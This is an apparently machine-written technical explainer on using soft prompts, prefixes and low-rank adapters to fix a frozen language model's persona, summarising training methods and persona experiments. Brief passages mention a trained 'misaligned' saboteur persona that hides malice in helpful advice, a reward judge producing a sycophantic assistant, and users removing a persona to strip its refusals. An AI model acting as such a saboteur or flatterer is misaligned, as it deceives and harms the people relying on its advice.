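# Soft Prompts, Prefixes and Adapters as Ways to Fix a Language Model's Persona

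## What it means to fix a persona while the model stays frozen

Soft prompts, prefixes and adapters are small trained additions to a large language model. Developers use them to change how the model behaves without changing the model itself. They can change its persona, the stable character it shows in its answers, including its manner, apparent values and self-description.

Suppose a company runs an advice line for people in debt and wants the same assistant in every conversation, gentle in tone but candid enough to tell a customer that a repayment plan will not work. The company has downloaded a model that anyone may copy and run, but it cannot afford to retrain it. Ordinary retraining updates every number in the model and produces a complete modified copy that the company must store. GPT-3, a well-known model of the time, has 175 billion such numbers (Li and Liang, 2021, *Prefix-Tuning*).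 A second product with a different character would need a second copy. The company therefore needs another method, and the available methods differ in where they act inside the model.

### Tokens, attention and weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 entries. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and the model then produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

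In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, while the rest of the layer handles one token at a time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the standard form of attention. Three matrices compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. To update a token, the layer scores how well its query matches the key of each token so far. Softmax turns these scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the layer adds up the values in those proportions. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d + Mask)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query and key vector, and the mask excludes later tokens. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called attention heads.

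The fractions sum to one, so whatever one token gains, the others lose. If three tokens have match scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them fractions of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth item with a score of 2 changes the fractions to about 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The new item receives two fifths of the head's attention, and the original three fractions all shrink by the same proportion. The attention share of a set of tokens is the sum of their fractions.

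Training sets the numbers in the matrices, which are called the model's weights. These are different from the softmax fractions that engineers call "attention weights", which change with every sentence. A frozen base model is one whose weights stay the same while a developer trains an add-on for it.

A frozen model can still behave very differently from one input to the next, because its output depends on all the preceding text. Li and Liang give the example of adding "Barack" as context, which makes the model assign a much higher probability to "Obama" as the next word without any change to its weights.

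### The persona as a pattern in text

A persona is a regularity in the text a model produces, not a labelled part of its weights, so an observer has to infer it from many answers. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) criticise the word as common in research but vague, and define a persona as the set of underlying characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. On their account, behaviour may vary with the situation but values may not. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because the person and the situation together still predict what they will write.

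Where do a model's personas come from? Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model first learns to simulate a great many characters, because predicting text by and about people requires it. Later training on dialogues then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They keep the Assistant apart from the model that generates it, much as one keeps a character apart from the author, and they think it sensible to speak of the character's beliefs and values where it may be fraught to speak of the model's. They leave open how complete this account is. Its practical upshot for the debt company is that a downloaded chat model already has a default character, and the company's assistant must displace or reshape it. (Marks and colleagues reserve "base model" for a model that has not yet had the later training. A frozen base model may have had it or not.)

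Character shows more in how an assistant answers than in what the answer contains. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, illustrate this with a user who asks where to buy steroids. A sarcastic assistant, a poetic one and a caring one all decline to help, each in its own way. Their personas include a "loving" assistant, which validates feelings and offers hopeful support, and a "flourishing" one, which tells hard truths. The debt company wants some of both, so besides choosing a tone, it must decide what the assistant does when kindness and candour conflict.

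*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses notation that separates a persona from whatever brings it out. Let s_p(x, y) score how strongly an answer y, given in situation x, expresses persona p. For a model with weights θ and instruction c, E_p(θ; c, x) is the average score over the answers the model produces. The same model can score low under its default instruction and high under one that explicitly asks for p. In that case, the persona was available all along, even though it was not the one customers encountered under the default instruction.

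### Four places to put a persona

The easiest place to put the persona is a system prompt, which is text that the program places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The company writes, "Be gentle, and tell customers the truth about their position." Anyone can read the instruction, and anyone on the staff can edit it. But it has to consist of real tokens, so the company can only choose among the embeddings that the model already has.

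A soft prompt drops that restriction. It consists of trained vectors that are placed among the input embeddings, usually in front, and need not match any real words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, say it has the same kind of effect as text preceding the input. The company would train the vectors on examples of the assistant it wants, and would end up with a short block of numbers that works like an instruction but that nobody can read.

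A prefix also consists of trained vectors, but every attention layer receives its own set and treats them as if they were earlier tokens. Li and Liang call them "virtual tokens". A soft prompt enters at the bottom of the model and is then transformed by the frozen layers, whereas a prefix supplies each layer directly with keys and values to attend to. Li and Liang also suggest using prefixes for personalisation, with one frozen model serving many users at once and a separate prefix for each, trained only on that user's data. The debt company could likewise train a separate prefix for its second product.

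A system prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors belong to real words. A soft prompt can in turn be converted into a prefix, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves. Because of the mask, the positions that hold the soft prompt can attend only to one another, so their keys and values at every layer are the same whatever the customer writes later. Storing those keys and values gives a prefix with exactly the same effect on the customer's text, provided the software numbers the positions consistently. The conversions generally don't work in reverse. Li and Liang regard trained embeddings as more expressive than words, and free vectors at all layers as more expressive still.

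An adapter is any small trained module that changes how a frozen model computes. Some adapters are extra layers inserted between the existing ones. Others are low-rank updates, which add the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. *LoRA* (2021) introduced these updates and gave them their name. The debt company's adapter would act on every token that passed through the model, without occupying any position in the text as words or virtual tokens.

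### Two senses of "without changing its weights"

All these add-ons leave the model's weights unchanged, but "unchanged" does not mean the same thing for all of them.

A soft prompt or a prefix adds vectors that the company trained, but it doesn't change the model's computation. The same matrices turn the customer's words into queries, keys and values, and the same softmax divides up the attention, some of which now goes to the added vectors. Deleting these vectors is enough to restore the original model.

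An adapter also leaves the base model's stored weights unchanged, but a modified layer given the same vectors as before produces a different result, even if the text is a single word long. A low-rank update has the same shape as the matrix it modifies, so the company can add the two together and keep only the sum. *LoRA* recommends this for deployment, since the merged model runs as fast as a fully retrained one. According to *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on running many such updates side by side, this distinguishes low-rank updates from earlier adapters and soft prompts, which add some work to every run. After the merge, however, "the weights are unchanged" describes only how the training was done. An auditor who compared the file on the company's server with the published model would find altered numbers. The company can undo the merge only if it has kept the update or the original.

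If we count the prefix as part of the model, adding one changes the function that the model computes from the customer's text, just as adding an adapter does. Nobody could tell from the chat window which add-on was in use. But the two work differently. A prefix acts only through attention, so it competes for attention share with everything else in the conversation, and its effect depends on what the frozen layers do with it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains this in terms of the internal state that a model builds up as it processes text. Pretraining fixes the rule by which the model updates that state, and the rule limits what any input can achieve, although trained vectors escape some of the limits on real words. Changing the weights can alter both the rule and the way the model turns its state into predictions. If the debt company wants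 behaviour that the frozen layers cannot produce from any input, no prefix will produce it, but an adapter might.

### When a persona counts as hard-wired

People who want a persona "built into" a model usually want more than one thing, and it is better to test for these separately. A persona is hard-wired to the extent that it passes three tests:

1. It appears unasked, with nothing in the text requesting it.
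2. It survives later input, including a long conversation.
3. User text cannot switch it off.

All three are matters of degree, and a persona may do well on one and badly on another. In the notation above, the first is how high E_p is when c contains no request for p. The second is how high it stays as the situation x grows to include hours of dialogue, and the third is how high it stays when someone has written x to lower it. In each case the add-on counts as part of the model.

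A system prompt fails the first test because it is a request. Soft prompts and prefixes are harder to classify because no words ask for the persona, but trained vectors take the place of those words. The fair way to test them is to load the add-on, write nothing about character, and read the answers. This matters to the debt company because its staff will build new tools on the same model, and somebody will forget to paste in the instruction. Developers in general also have reason to care about the default character. Maiya and colleagues recall chatbots that threatened their users or flattered them excessively.

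Safety researchers also worry that a character may be only a role laid over some other default. Maiya and colleagues contrast a trained character with superficial role-play in this sense. Minder and colleagues fear that values introduced only after pretraining may form a "thin overlay" that later training can erode, and they would rather instill the values from the start. If they are right, every add-on to a frozen model has this problem, because it is added after pretraining.

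In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) distinguish constructing a persona from stabilising it, and argue that good work on the first is wasted without the second. They are concerned with persona drift, the gradual loss of a persona as a conversation grows, even when nobody attacks it. For written personas, *Persistent Personas?* (2025) offers one plausible explanation, which is that the accumulating dialogue dilutes the effect of the description. This is easy to believe of anything that competes for attention under softmax, including a prefix. An adapter doesn't compete for attention, though a long transcript could still pull the model's answers away from the persona. The company's customers are likely to be distressed and may talk for an hour, so it needs the assistant to still have the approved persona at the end. Drift also troubles safety researchers because a filter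 that looks for attacks won't detect it.

In the remaining test, an adversary, or at least an insistent user, tells the assistant to drop its persona or adopt another. Some requests to change how the assistant responds are legitimate. A customer who asks for shorter answers should get them, and under Minder and colleagues' definition, short and long replies can come from the same persona as long as its values stay the same. The debt company's assistant would fail the test if a customer could talk it into approving a ruinous loan. The test also matters to safety researchers when a model's refusal to do harm depends on its persona, because anyone who can remove the persona can also remove the refusal.

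The personas that Maiya and colleagues trained include a "misaligned" one, a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. This saboteur could pass the three tests as well as the gentle assistant could. *LLM Persona Unlearning* therefore pursues the opposite aim, making a chosen persona hard to elicit even when the model is instructed to adopt it.

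## How soft prompts and prefixes are built and trained

Training a soft prompt or a prefix is like training a model, except that only the added vectors change. The debt company would collect customer messages and pair each one with a reply its staff would be glad to send. The messages should contain no instructions about character, because the vectors are supposed to replace them.

### Training a soft prompt

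The developer first chooses a length m, the number of vectors, and gives them starting values. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each vector holds 4,096 numbers, as a real embedding does, so the soft prompt is a table P with m rows and 4,096 columns. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It looks up the embeddings X of a customer's message and puts P in front of them, which gives the sequence [P; X].
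2. The frozen model processes this sequence and produces a probability for each token of the desired reply.
3. The program computes the loss, which is high when those probabilities are low.
4. It works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in P, and moves those numbers in the direction that lowers the loss.

The loss in step 3 is

L(P) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

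where θ stands for the frozen weights, x for the message and yₜ for the t-th token of the desired reply. If the model gives a desired token a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.4, it adds only 0.9. The list of responses in step 4 is called the gradient. To find it, the program works backwards from the loss through every frozen layer to the input. The frozen weights enter into this calculation, but the program doesn't update them.

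Freezing the model saves more memory than time. Ordinary training stores a gradient for every weight and, with the popular Adam method, two running averages per weight. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed in practice at 12 to 20 times that of the weights alone. A soft prompt or prefix needs gradients and averages only for its own small set of numbers, but the backward calculation still has to cross the model. Li and Liang took 0.2 hours to train a prefix on one pass through 22,000 examples, compared with about 0.3 hours to retrain the whole model.

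Lester and colleagues usually trained 100 vectors for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples in each step. They then looked up the real words closest to each trained vector. These words tended to have similar meanings ("completely", "totally", "altogether"), but the sequence did not read as an instruction.

### Training a prefix

For a prefix, the developer creates m trainable keys and m trainable values for every layer, and each layer stacks them on top of the keys and values it computes from the text. Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonCACHE*, write this as

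K̃ = [P_K; K] and Ṽ = [P_V; V]

Attention then becomes softmax(QK̃ᵀ/√d + Mask)Ṽ. Each token's output is a weighted average of the m prefix values and the values of the real tokens so far. The loss is the same as for a soft prompt, but training adjusts P_K and P_V at all 32 layers.

The prefix also has an indirect effect. Each layer computes its keys and values from the previous layer's output, so the deeper layers receive representations of a customer's words that the prefix has already altered.

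*Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) found that in prefixes that store long documents, the keys stayed fairly stable during training and steered attention to positions in the prefix, while the values stored most of the content. Keys from one task also worked for another.

The developer also has to decide what text to train on. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes to stand in for documents of 100,000 tokens or more. They first trained on the document's own text. With the resulting prefix, the model reproduced the document perfectly but answered other kinds of question badly. They then had the model quiz itself about the document and trained the prefix on those conversations by distillation, so that the frozen model with the prefix would give each token the same probability as the same model with the document in its context. With these prefixes, the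 model performed as well as it did with the full document and used 38.6 times less memory. The debt company could make the same mistake by training on a written description of its assistant, and end up with a prefix that makes the model recite the description. Training on conversations in which the assistant behaves as described would be safer.

### Which layers, which position and what length

In 2021, Li and Liang published a set of ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, that strongly influenced the design of prefixes. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights, small by today's standards, to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. They scored the sentences with BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with human-written answers on a scale up to 100.

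Li and Liang's full prefix scored 69.7. When they trained vectors only at the input, in effect a soft prompt, the score was 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty. Going from ten to twenty did not help, so a lack of vectors does not fully explain the lower scores. Li and Liang concluded that training the embeddings alone was not expressive enough.

They also tried placing the trained vectors between the table and the sentence instead of in front of both. That scored 67.9 with one position and 66.7 with twenty. Their explanation is that vectors placed after the table can affect how the model writes the sentence but not how it reads the table, because earlier tokens cannot attend to them. For a persona, this is a reason to put the vectors first, where they can affect both how the model reads a customer's message and how it replies.

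The best prefix length was about 10 positions for turning tables into text and about 200 for summarizing news articles. Longer prefixes fitted the training examples better but did slightly worse on new ones, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

Lester and colleagues later trained soft prompts for T5, a family of Google models, at several sizes. On a set of language-understanding tasks, soft prompts performed worse than full retraining in the smaller models but matched it in the largest, which had 11 billion weights. The largest model did well even with a single trained vector. Most of the smaller models needed more than one vector to perform well, but going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains.

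Size doesn't make soft prompts and prefixes equivalent, however. Gupta and colleagues compared them on graduate-level science questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Soft prompts brought only modest gains, while prefixes reached 41.9% and beat full retraining. On competition mathematics, none of the methods improved on the untouched model. A method that works well for one kind of task may therefore work poorly for another, and setting a persona is not much like either of these tasks.

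### Starting values and the discarded network

The simplest way to initialize the vectors is with random numbers. Li and Liang found that this gave poor and erratic results when training examples were scarce, and that starting from the keys and values the model computes for real words worked much better. Relevant words such as "summarization" did slightly better than irrelevant ones such as "elephant", but both did better than random numbers. For soft prompts, Lester and colleagues found that the starting point made a large difference in small models and none in their largest.

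The starting point of a prefix still matters in recent work. In *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), starting each document's prefix from the document's own opening, rather than from an arbitrary text, cut the initial loss by more than half and the final loss by about 10%. For a persona, the natural equivalent is a written instruction. Written text already amounts to an untrained prefix, so the debt company can copy the keys and values of its best system prompt, cut or padded to m positions, and train from there. If the prompt is exactly m positions long, the assistant begins training with the behaviour that the prompt produces.

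Li and Liang had a further difficulty with prefixes. When they trained the keys and values directly, the results were slightly worse and depended heavily on the starting values and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. They solved this by giving each position i a shorter vector P′[i], of 512 numbers in the restaurant task, and training a network to expand it into that position's keys and values at every layer:

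P[i] = MLP(P′[i])

Reparameterisation trains a short vector for each position together with a plain neural network, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that turns each vector into keys and values. After training, the program runs the network once for each position, saves the results, and deletes the network.

The network is much larger than the prefix, though still small compared with the model. In the Llama model, each prefix position takes 65,536 numbers, so a prefix of 20 positions takes about 1.3 million. Even a single matrix that expanded 512 numbers into 65,536 would contain 33.6 million, about 26 times as many.

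Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*, argue that reparameterisation helps because one short vector determines both the key and the value, giving them a shared structure. In their experiments, it raised BLEU on the restaurant task from 68.0 to 69.9 and ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, on news summaries from 29.89 to 34.36. They also prove that, in a simplified model of one attention head, the error in estimating keys and values from n examples may shrink as slowly as 1/log n if the two are independent, but can shrink like √(log n/n) if they share a source. Leaving out constants, going from ten thousand examples to a million cuts the first error by a third and the second by a factor of eight. A real model has many heads in many layers, so these rates explain why reparameterisation helps better than they explain how much it helps.

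The network is no longer essential. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts without one, and Eyuboglu and colleagues initialized their prefixes with the keys and values of real text, then trained them directly. This initialization may work for a related reason, because a real token's key and value also come from a single vector.

### Size, storage and swapping

Suppose the debt company chooses 20 positions for the Llama model. Its soft prompt contains 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. A prefix needs a key and a value at each of the 32 layers, and both are 1,024 numbers wide, so it contains 20 × 32 × 2 × 1,024 = 1,310,720 numbers, 16 times as many. (Keys and values are narrower than embeddings in this model because several attention heads share them. At full width the prefix would be four times larger.)

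The soft prompt takes up less space on disk than the prefix, but the two use the same amount of cache memory when the model runs. The program keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The frozen layers turn the 20 soft-prompt vectors into 20 keys and values per layer, which take up as much of the cache as the prefix does. The table gives sizes at two bytes per number and includes a 300-token written system prompt for comparison.

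| | Numbers stored | Size on disk | Space in the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 81,920 | 0.16 MB | 2.6 MB |
| Prefix, 20 positions | 1,310,720 | 2.6 MB | 2.6 MB |
| System prompt, 300 tokens | 300 token numbers | about 1 KB | 39 MB |
| Retrained copy of the model | 8 billion | 16 GB | none |

At these sizes, storing a separate persona for every user is practical. A million prefixes would take up about 2.6 terabytes, and a million soft prompts about 164 gigabytes.

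When a message arrives, the program looks up the file for that customer or product. If the file holds a soft prompt, the program joins its vectors to the embeddings of the message and runs the model on the whole sequence. If it holds a prefix, the program copies the keys and values into the KV cache and then processes the message as though it were continuing an earlier text. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that software for serving language models already manages a separate cache for each user, so a prefix fits in easily. The program can swap personas between conversations by loading a different file, and the company can remove a user's persona by deleting that user's file.

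One batch of requests can also mix personas. Graphics processors are most efficient when they handle many requests together, and because every request uses the same frozen weights, each can have its own soft prompt or prefix. Lester and colleagues ran five soft prompts for the same task in one batch and took a majority vote, which scored 91.3 on average, compared with 90.5 for a typical single prompt.

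Eyuboglu and colleagues could place separately trained prefixes for different documents one after another in the cache and query them together. A company might hope to combine a persona prefix with a prefix for its product manual in the same way, but a character and a document may not combine as well as two documents do. The company also can't expect to reuse its prefixes on a new model, because training fits a prefix's keys to the queries of one particular model.

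### Generating the vectors with another network

Even a small training run becomes a burden when a company has to repeat it for every customer. The company can instead train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes a description and outputs the vectors in one pass. During training, the program feeds the hypernetwork a description, puts the resulting vectors into the frozen model, measures the same loss as before on the desired answer, and sends the gradient back through the vectors to update the hypernetwork's weights. After training on many descriptions, the hypernetwork can produce vectors for a new one without further training.

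Phang (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting*, built a hypernetwork of this kind from Meta's Llama 2. It reads a task definition and some worked examples, followed by 16 "gist" tokens. These tokens can attend to everything before them, but the model that answers the question can attend only to the gist tokens. Any information from the examples therefore has to pass through the gist tokens' keys and values, which form a prefix. The hypernetwork is the same Llama model with a low-rank update switched on, so the machine needs to hold only one set of Llama weights.

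On tasks absent from its training data, the basic hypernetwork scored 40.2. A model retrained to use the written task definition alone scored 39.7, and one given both the definition and the full examples scored 52.7. The best version of the hypernetwork reached 48.2, but only with extra training and with the definition kept in the input as ordinary text. Compression into 16 positions evidently lost a good deal of information. Phang found the generated prefixes more useful as starting points for further training, which gave better results.

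A user profile could replace the task definition as the hypernetwork's input. For the debt company, the profile might record that a customer prefers plain language and has asked for reminders, and the hypernetwork would turn it into a personal prefix. The hypernetwork would first need a large training set of profiles paired with suitable conversations (Phang used over a thousand tasks for the scores above). A written profile in the system prompt is a strong alternative, because the model can attend to every word of it.

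### Training by reward

All the methods so far need examples of the desired replies, but reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own replies. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, applied it to soft prompts for mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the soft prompt that gives the highest average reward.

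They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares answers to the same question. If the model writes four answers with the current soft prompt and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts e to make the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, with a limit on the size of each update. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the comparison doesn't indicate how to adjust e.

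Xu and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On one set of problems, the untouched model answered 32.9% correctly on average. A soft prompt trained on worked solutions lowered this to 28.5%, while one trained by reward raised it to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning on all the model's weights reached 47.6%. The gap was much wider in a model with 8 billion weights, where full training reached 65.3% and the best soft prompts about 41%. Their method took between a sixth and a third of the resources needed for full training.

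They also trained several soft prompts together, starting each from a different written strategy, such as setting up equations or splitting the problem into cases. To keep the prompts from becoming too similar, they added a small reward whenever a classifier could tell from an answer which prompt had produced it. A company running two assistants on one model could use the same method to keep their characters distinct.

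There are no correct answers to check a persona against, so the reward would have to come from a person or a model that judges character. The reward could be the score s_p(x, y), which measures how strongly answer y expresses persona p in situation x. Training would then search for the soft prompt with the highest E_p. The result would depend heavily on the judge. If the judge scores agreement as kindness, the debt company will get an assistant that approves of every repayment plan.

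## Experiments that store personas as learned vectors

Researchers have mostly trained soft prompts and prefixes for tasks such as summarizing text. Fewer experiments have used them to store a persona, and "persona" has meant different things in those experiments: a person's political opinions, a fictional speaker's job and hobbies, a listener's taste in music, or a degree of extraversion. The debt company needs an assistant with its own manner and values, and each of these covers only part of that.

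### A respondent's opinions

In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, Li, Peris and colleagues (2023) turned survey answers into prefixes, using American opinion polls with 18,339 respondents and 1,476 multiple-choice questions. They gave each respondent i a vector uᵢ of 16 numbers and each question j a vector qⱼ, and adjusted both until the inner product ⟨uᵢ, qⱼ⟩ came close to the respondent's answer, coded from 0 to 1. Respondents who answer alike end up with similar vectors. This technique, called collaborative filtering, is common in film and product recommendation and doesn't involve a language model.

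A small network, shared by all respondents, then expanded the 16 numbers into a prefix with a single position, and the frozen model answered poll questions with that prefix loaded. For comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the prefix with text giving either 13 demographic traits or the respondent's own answers to the five most similar questions. They tested four older models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. The models predicted 60–62% of answers correctly with prefixes and 34–39% with the best text alternative.

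Personal detail accounts for only part of that gap. When Li and colleagues replaced each respondent's vector with the average for that person's political party, accuracy was still 53–56%. Models given the written list of 13 traits, which also named the party, reached only 32–38%. The network had been trained on poll answers and those models had not, so much of the advantage probably came from learning how people answer polls.

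Another of their tests is fairer to written text, because it used respondents the network had never seen. Converting five of a person's answers into a prefix gave 47–49% accuracy, compared with 31–39% for five written answers, even though the written ones came from the most relevant questions. The vectors therefore seem to carry information about individuals that these models couldn't extract from text. Li and colleagues also tried soft prompts, which scored 0.3 to 2.8 points lower than prefixes.

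A model that picks the right option in a poll has matched someone's opinions. It may still sound nothing like them.

### A speaker learned from conversations

*PersonaChat* is a collection of conversations between paid participants, each playing a character described in a few sentences, such as "my father is a preacher". *PersonaPKT* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights and trained a separate prefix for each character from a handful of its conversations, without showing the model the description. A handful of conversations is too few to learn fluent dialogue from, so each character's prefix started as a copy of a shared prefix trained on 754 other characters.

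They scored the replies in four ways. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's reply and the one the volunteer wrote. For the C score, a classifier compares the reply with the description, adding 1 for each sentence the reply implies and subtracting 1 for each sentence it contradicts. Human raters judged fluency from 1 to 5 and consistency with the description from −1 to 1.

| | Word overlap | C score | Fluency | Consistency |
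|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, no persona | 18.16 | −0.01 | 3.68 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model, written persona | 18.64 | 0.20 | 3.59 | 0.18 |
| A retrained model for each character | 16.30 | 0.27 | 3.62 | 0.22 |
| Prefix, random start | 9.36 | 0.28 | 2.49 | 0.12 |
| Prefix, shared start | 16.35 | 0.14 | 3.71 | 0.17 |

Human raters found the prefix with a shared start about as consistent as a retrained model that could read the description. This is a good result for an add-on less than a thousandth the size of the model. But a score of 0.17 is low on a scale that goes up to 1, which suggests that most replies had nothing to do with the persona.

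The randomly initialized prefix had the highest C score and the worst replies. Asked about hobbies, the character with the preacher father answered "i am a preacher" three times in a row. Han and colleagues found many such repetitions, which the classifier scored as highly consistent. Similarly, if the debt company used a classifier to test whether its assistant sounded gentle, the assistant could score well by repeating "I understand how hard this is".

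Han and colleagues present the missing description as a privacy gain, which seems only partly right. If a prefix makes the model talk about going to church, the prefix contains the fact that the person goes to church, in a form that person can't inspect.

### Copying the description, and bland replies

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Prompting Tuning for Personalized Conversations with LLMs*, left the persona sentences in the model's input and trained soft prompts shared by all characters. The learned vectors therefore encode how to use a persona description rather than the persona itself. The main model in the experiments was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

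An ordinary soft prompt overfitted. Its replies repeated themselves and copied the persona sentences, with a BLEU overlap of 8.79. Despite the copying, human raters gave the replies only 1.33 for consistency, on a scale where 1 means irrelevant to the persona and 2 means consistent with it. Huang and colleagues then trained four soft prompts together with a small network that chose one of them for each context. Overlap with the persona fell to 2.07 and rated consistency rose to 1.89. A measure of variety, based on the share of distinct words and word pairs, rose from 7.9 to 14.3.

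However, the choice among soft prompts explains little of the added variety. When Huang and colleagues used their procedure with only one soft prompt, variety was already 14.2, compared with 13.3 for an ordinary soft prompt of eight vectors. The choosing network also used different soft prompts more often at different stages of a conversation. The one it often used early on tended to add emojis, while one it used later added few. This would be a fault for a company that wants the same manner throughout.

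Huang and colleagues also tested a low-rank update with a comparable number of trainable parameters. Its word overlap was 15.6, compared with 17.5 for their method and 6.8 for GPT-3.5, which had only written instructions. They conclude that prompting a more powerful model is no substitute for training. But word overlap penalizes good replies that differ from the volunteer's, and a model trained on thousands of these conversations has learned how the volunteers write.

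### A control with the wrong person

Huber, Fazelnia and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-to-Prefix*, used a simple control to determine how much of a persona vector's benefit comes from the persona. They work at Spotify, which already keeps a vector summarizing each listener's habits. They trained a small network to convert such a vector into one soft token, which they placed before the input to a frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For *PersonaChat*, they made the vectors by running each written persona through a smaller Llama model.

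The experiment measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the volunteer's real reply. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

| Added to the input | Length in tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 45.40 |
| Written persona | 47 | 30.00 |
| Soft token from a random persona | 1 | 26.56 |
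| Soft token from the right persona | 1 | 24.67 |

A token learned for a different person achieved about nine tenths of the improvement, and the right person's token lowered perplexity by only a further 1.89 points. Most of the gain on this dataset evidently came from general information about *PersonaChat* replies, which any token from the trained network would carry, although Huber and colleagues take the comparison as confirmation that the meaning in the vectors drives the gains. The written persona did worse than the wrong person's token, presumably because the model that read it had no training on this kind of conversation.

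The control gave a different result for news headlines matched to a reader's interests. A stranger's token barely helped (14.79 on ROUGE-L, compared with 14.66 for no token), while the reader's own token scored 16.75. For podcast recommendations, the listener's own token raised the hit rate by 2.2%, and a 41-token written profile raised it by 10.3%. Using both raised it by 13.7%, so the learned token held information that the profile lacked.

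The debt company could use this control with little effort by training one add-on for its gentle adviser and another for its second product, then swapping them and repeating its tests. Any score that stays the same after the swap isn't measuring character.

### Personality traits

Work from 2026 has moved from facts about a speaker towards temperament. The usual framework is the Big Five, which rates personality on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) trained a small network that turns five trait scores from 0 to 100 into a soft prompt of 64 vectors. The roughly 46,000 training examples came from dialogues written to show a high or low level of one trait and from Reddit users with known personality scores. They also trained the soft prompt to make the model fill in personality questionnaires as a person with those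 scores would.

The resulting soft prompts expressed the traits strongly but made the conversation less natural. Cho and colleagues therefore added a low-rank update and trained it to steer the model toward replies that sounded natural and still matched the target. Their results come from using the soft prompts and the low-rank update together.

In their main test, two copies of the model with different random profiles talked for ten turns, and a judge decided which showed more of a given trait. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges also rated how natural the dialogue was. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, as judged by human raters on 50 dialogues and by three language models on 100. One rival method is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it runs.

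| | Trait accuracy, humans | Naturalness, humans | Trait accuracy, models | Naturalness, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 73.3 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 39.4 |
| Activation steering | 78.5 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 2.6 |
| Low-rank update generated from the profile | 69.9 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.8 |
| Soft prompt plus low-rank update | 78.7 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 43.0 |

Human raters found the written prompt's conversation the most natural and scored it about five points behind the learned method on trait accuracy, a modest gap for a test of 50 dialogues. The model judges' scores showed a larger accuracy gap and favored the learned method on both measures. With Google's Gemma 2, however, the written prompt scored much higher on naturalness with the same judges, at 54.1 compared with 39.1. A developer who can write a good instruction may gain little from a soft prompt if the aim is a recognizable temperament.

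Fine gradations of a trait are harder to describe in a prompt. *FATE-5* also tested the profiles on two questionnaires that were not used in training. The scores from the model's answers correlated almost perfectly with the targets (0.97 to 0.99) and were typically off by 9 to 12 points out of 100. The test somewhat favours the soft prompt, because only the soft prompt was trained on questionnaires, and one of the new ones is a revision of one used in training. But *Fusian* (2026) also found that prompts control intensity poorly. In its tests on the Myers-Briggs personality types, correlations for prompting methods ranged from −0.38 to −0.61, so asking for more of a trait did not reliably produce more. One method that modified the model's weights also had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15), which suggests that changing the weights does not guarantee fine control.

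None of these results cleanly ranks soft prompts against written prompts or low-rank updates. In *FATE-5*, the generated low-rank update had neither the questionnaire training nor the later training for naturalness, and either omission could explain the difference. Other papers from 2026 control their comparisons more tightly. *Personality Latents* (2026) keeps the frozen model, the people, the prompts and the scoring the same, and changes only how the model learns about a person. It compares trained prefixes of 24 positions with a written summary of ten posts, a list of traits, and five of the person's posts in full. The list of traits comes from the same automatic scorers that later grade the replies, which should favour the written version.

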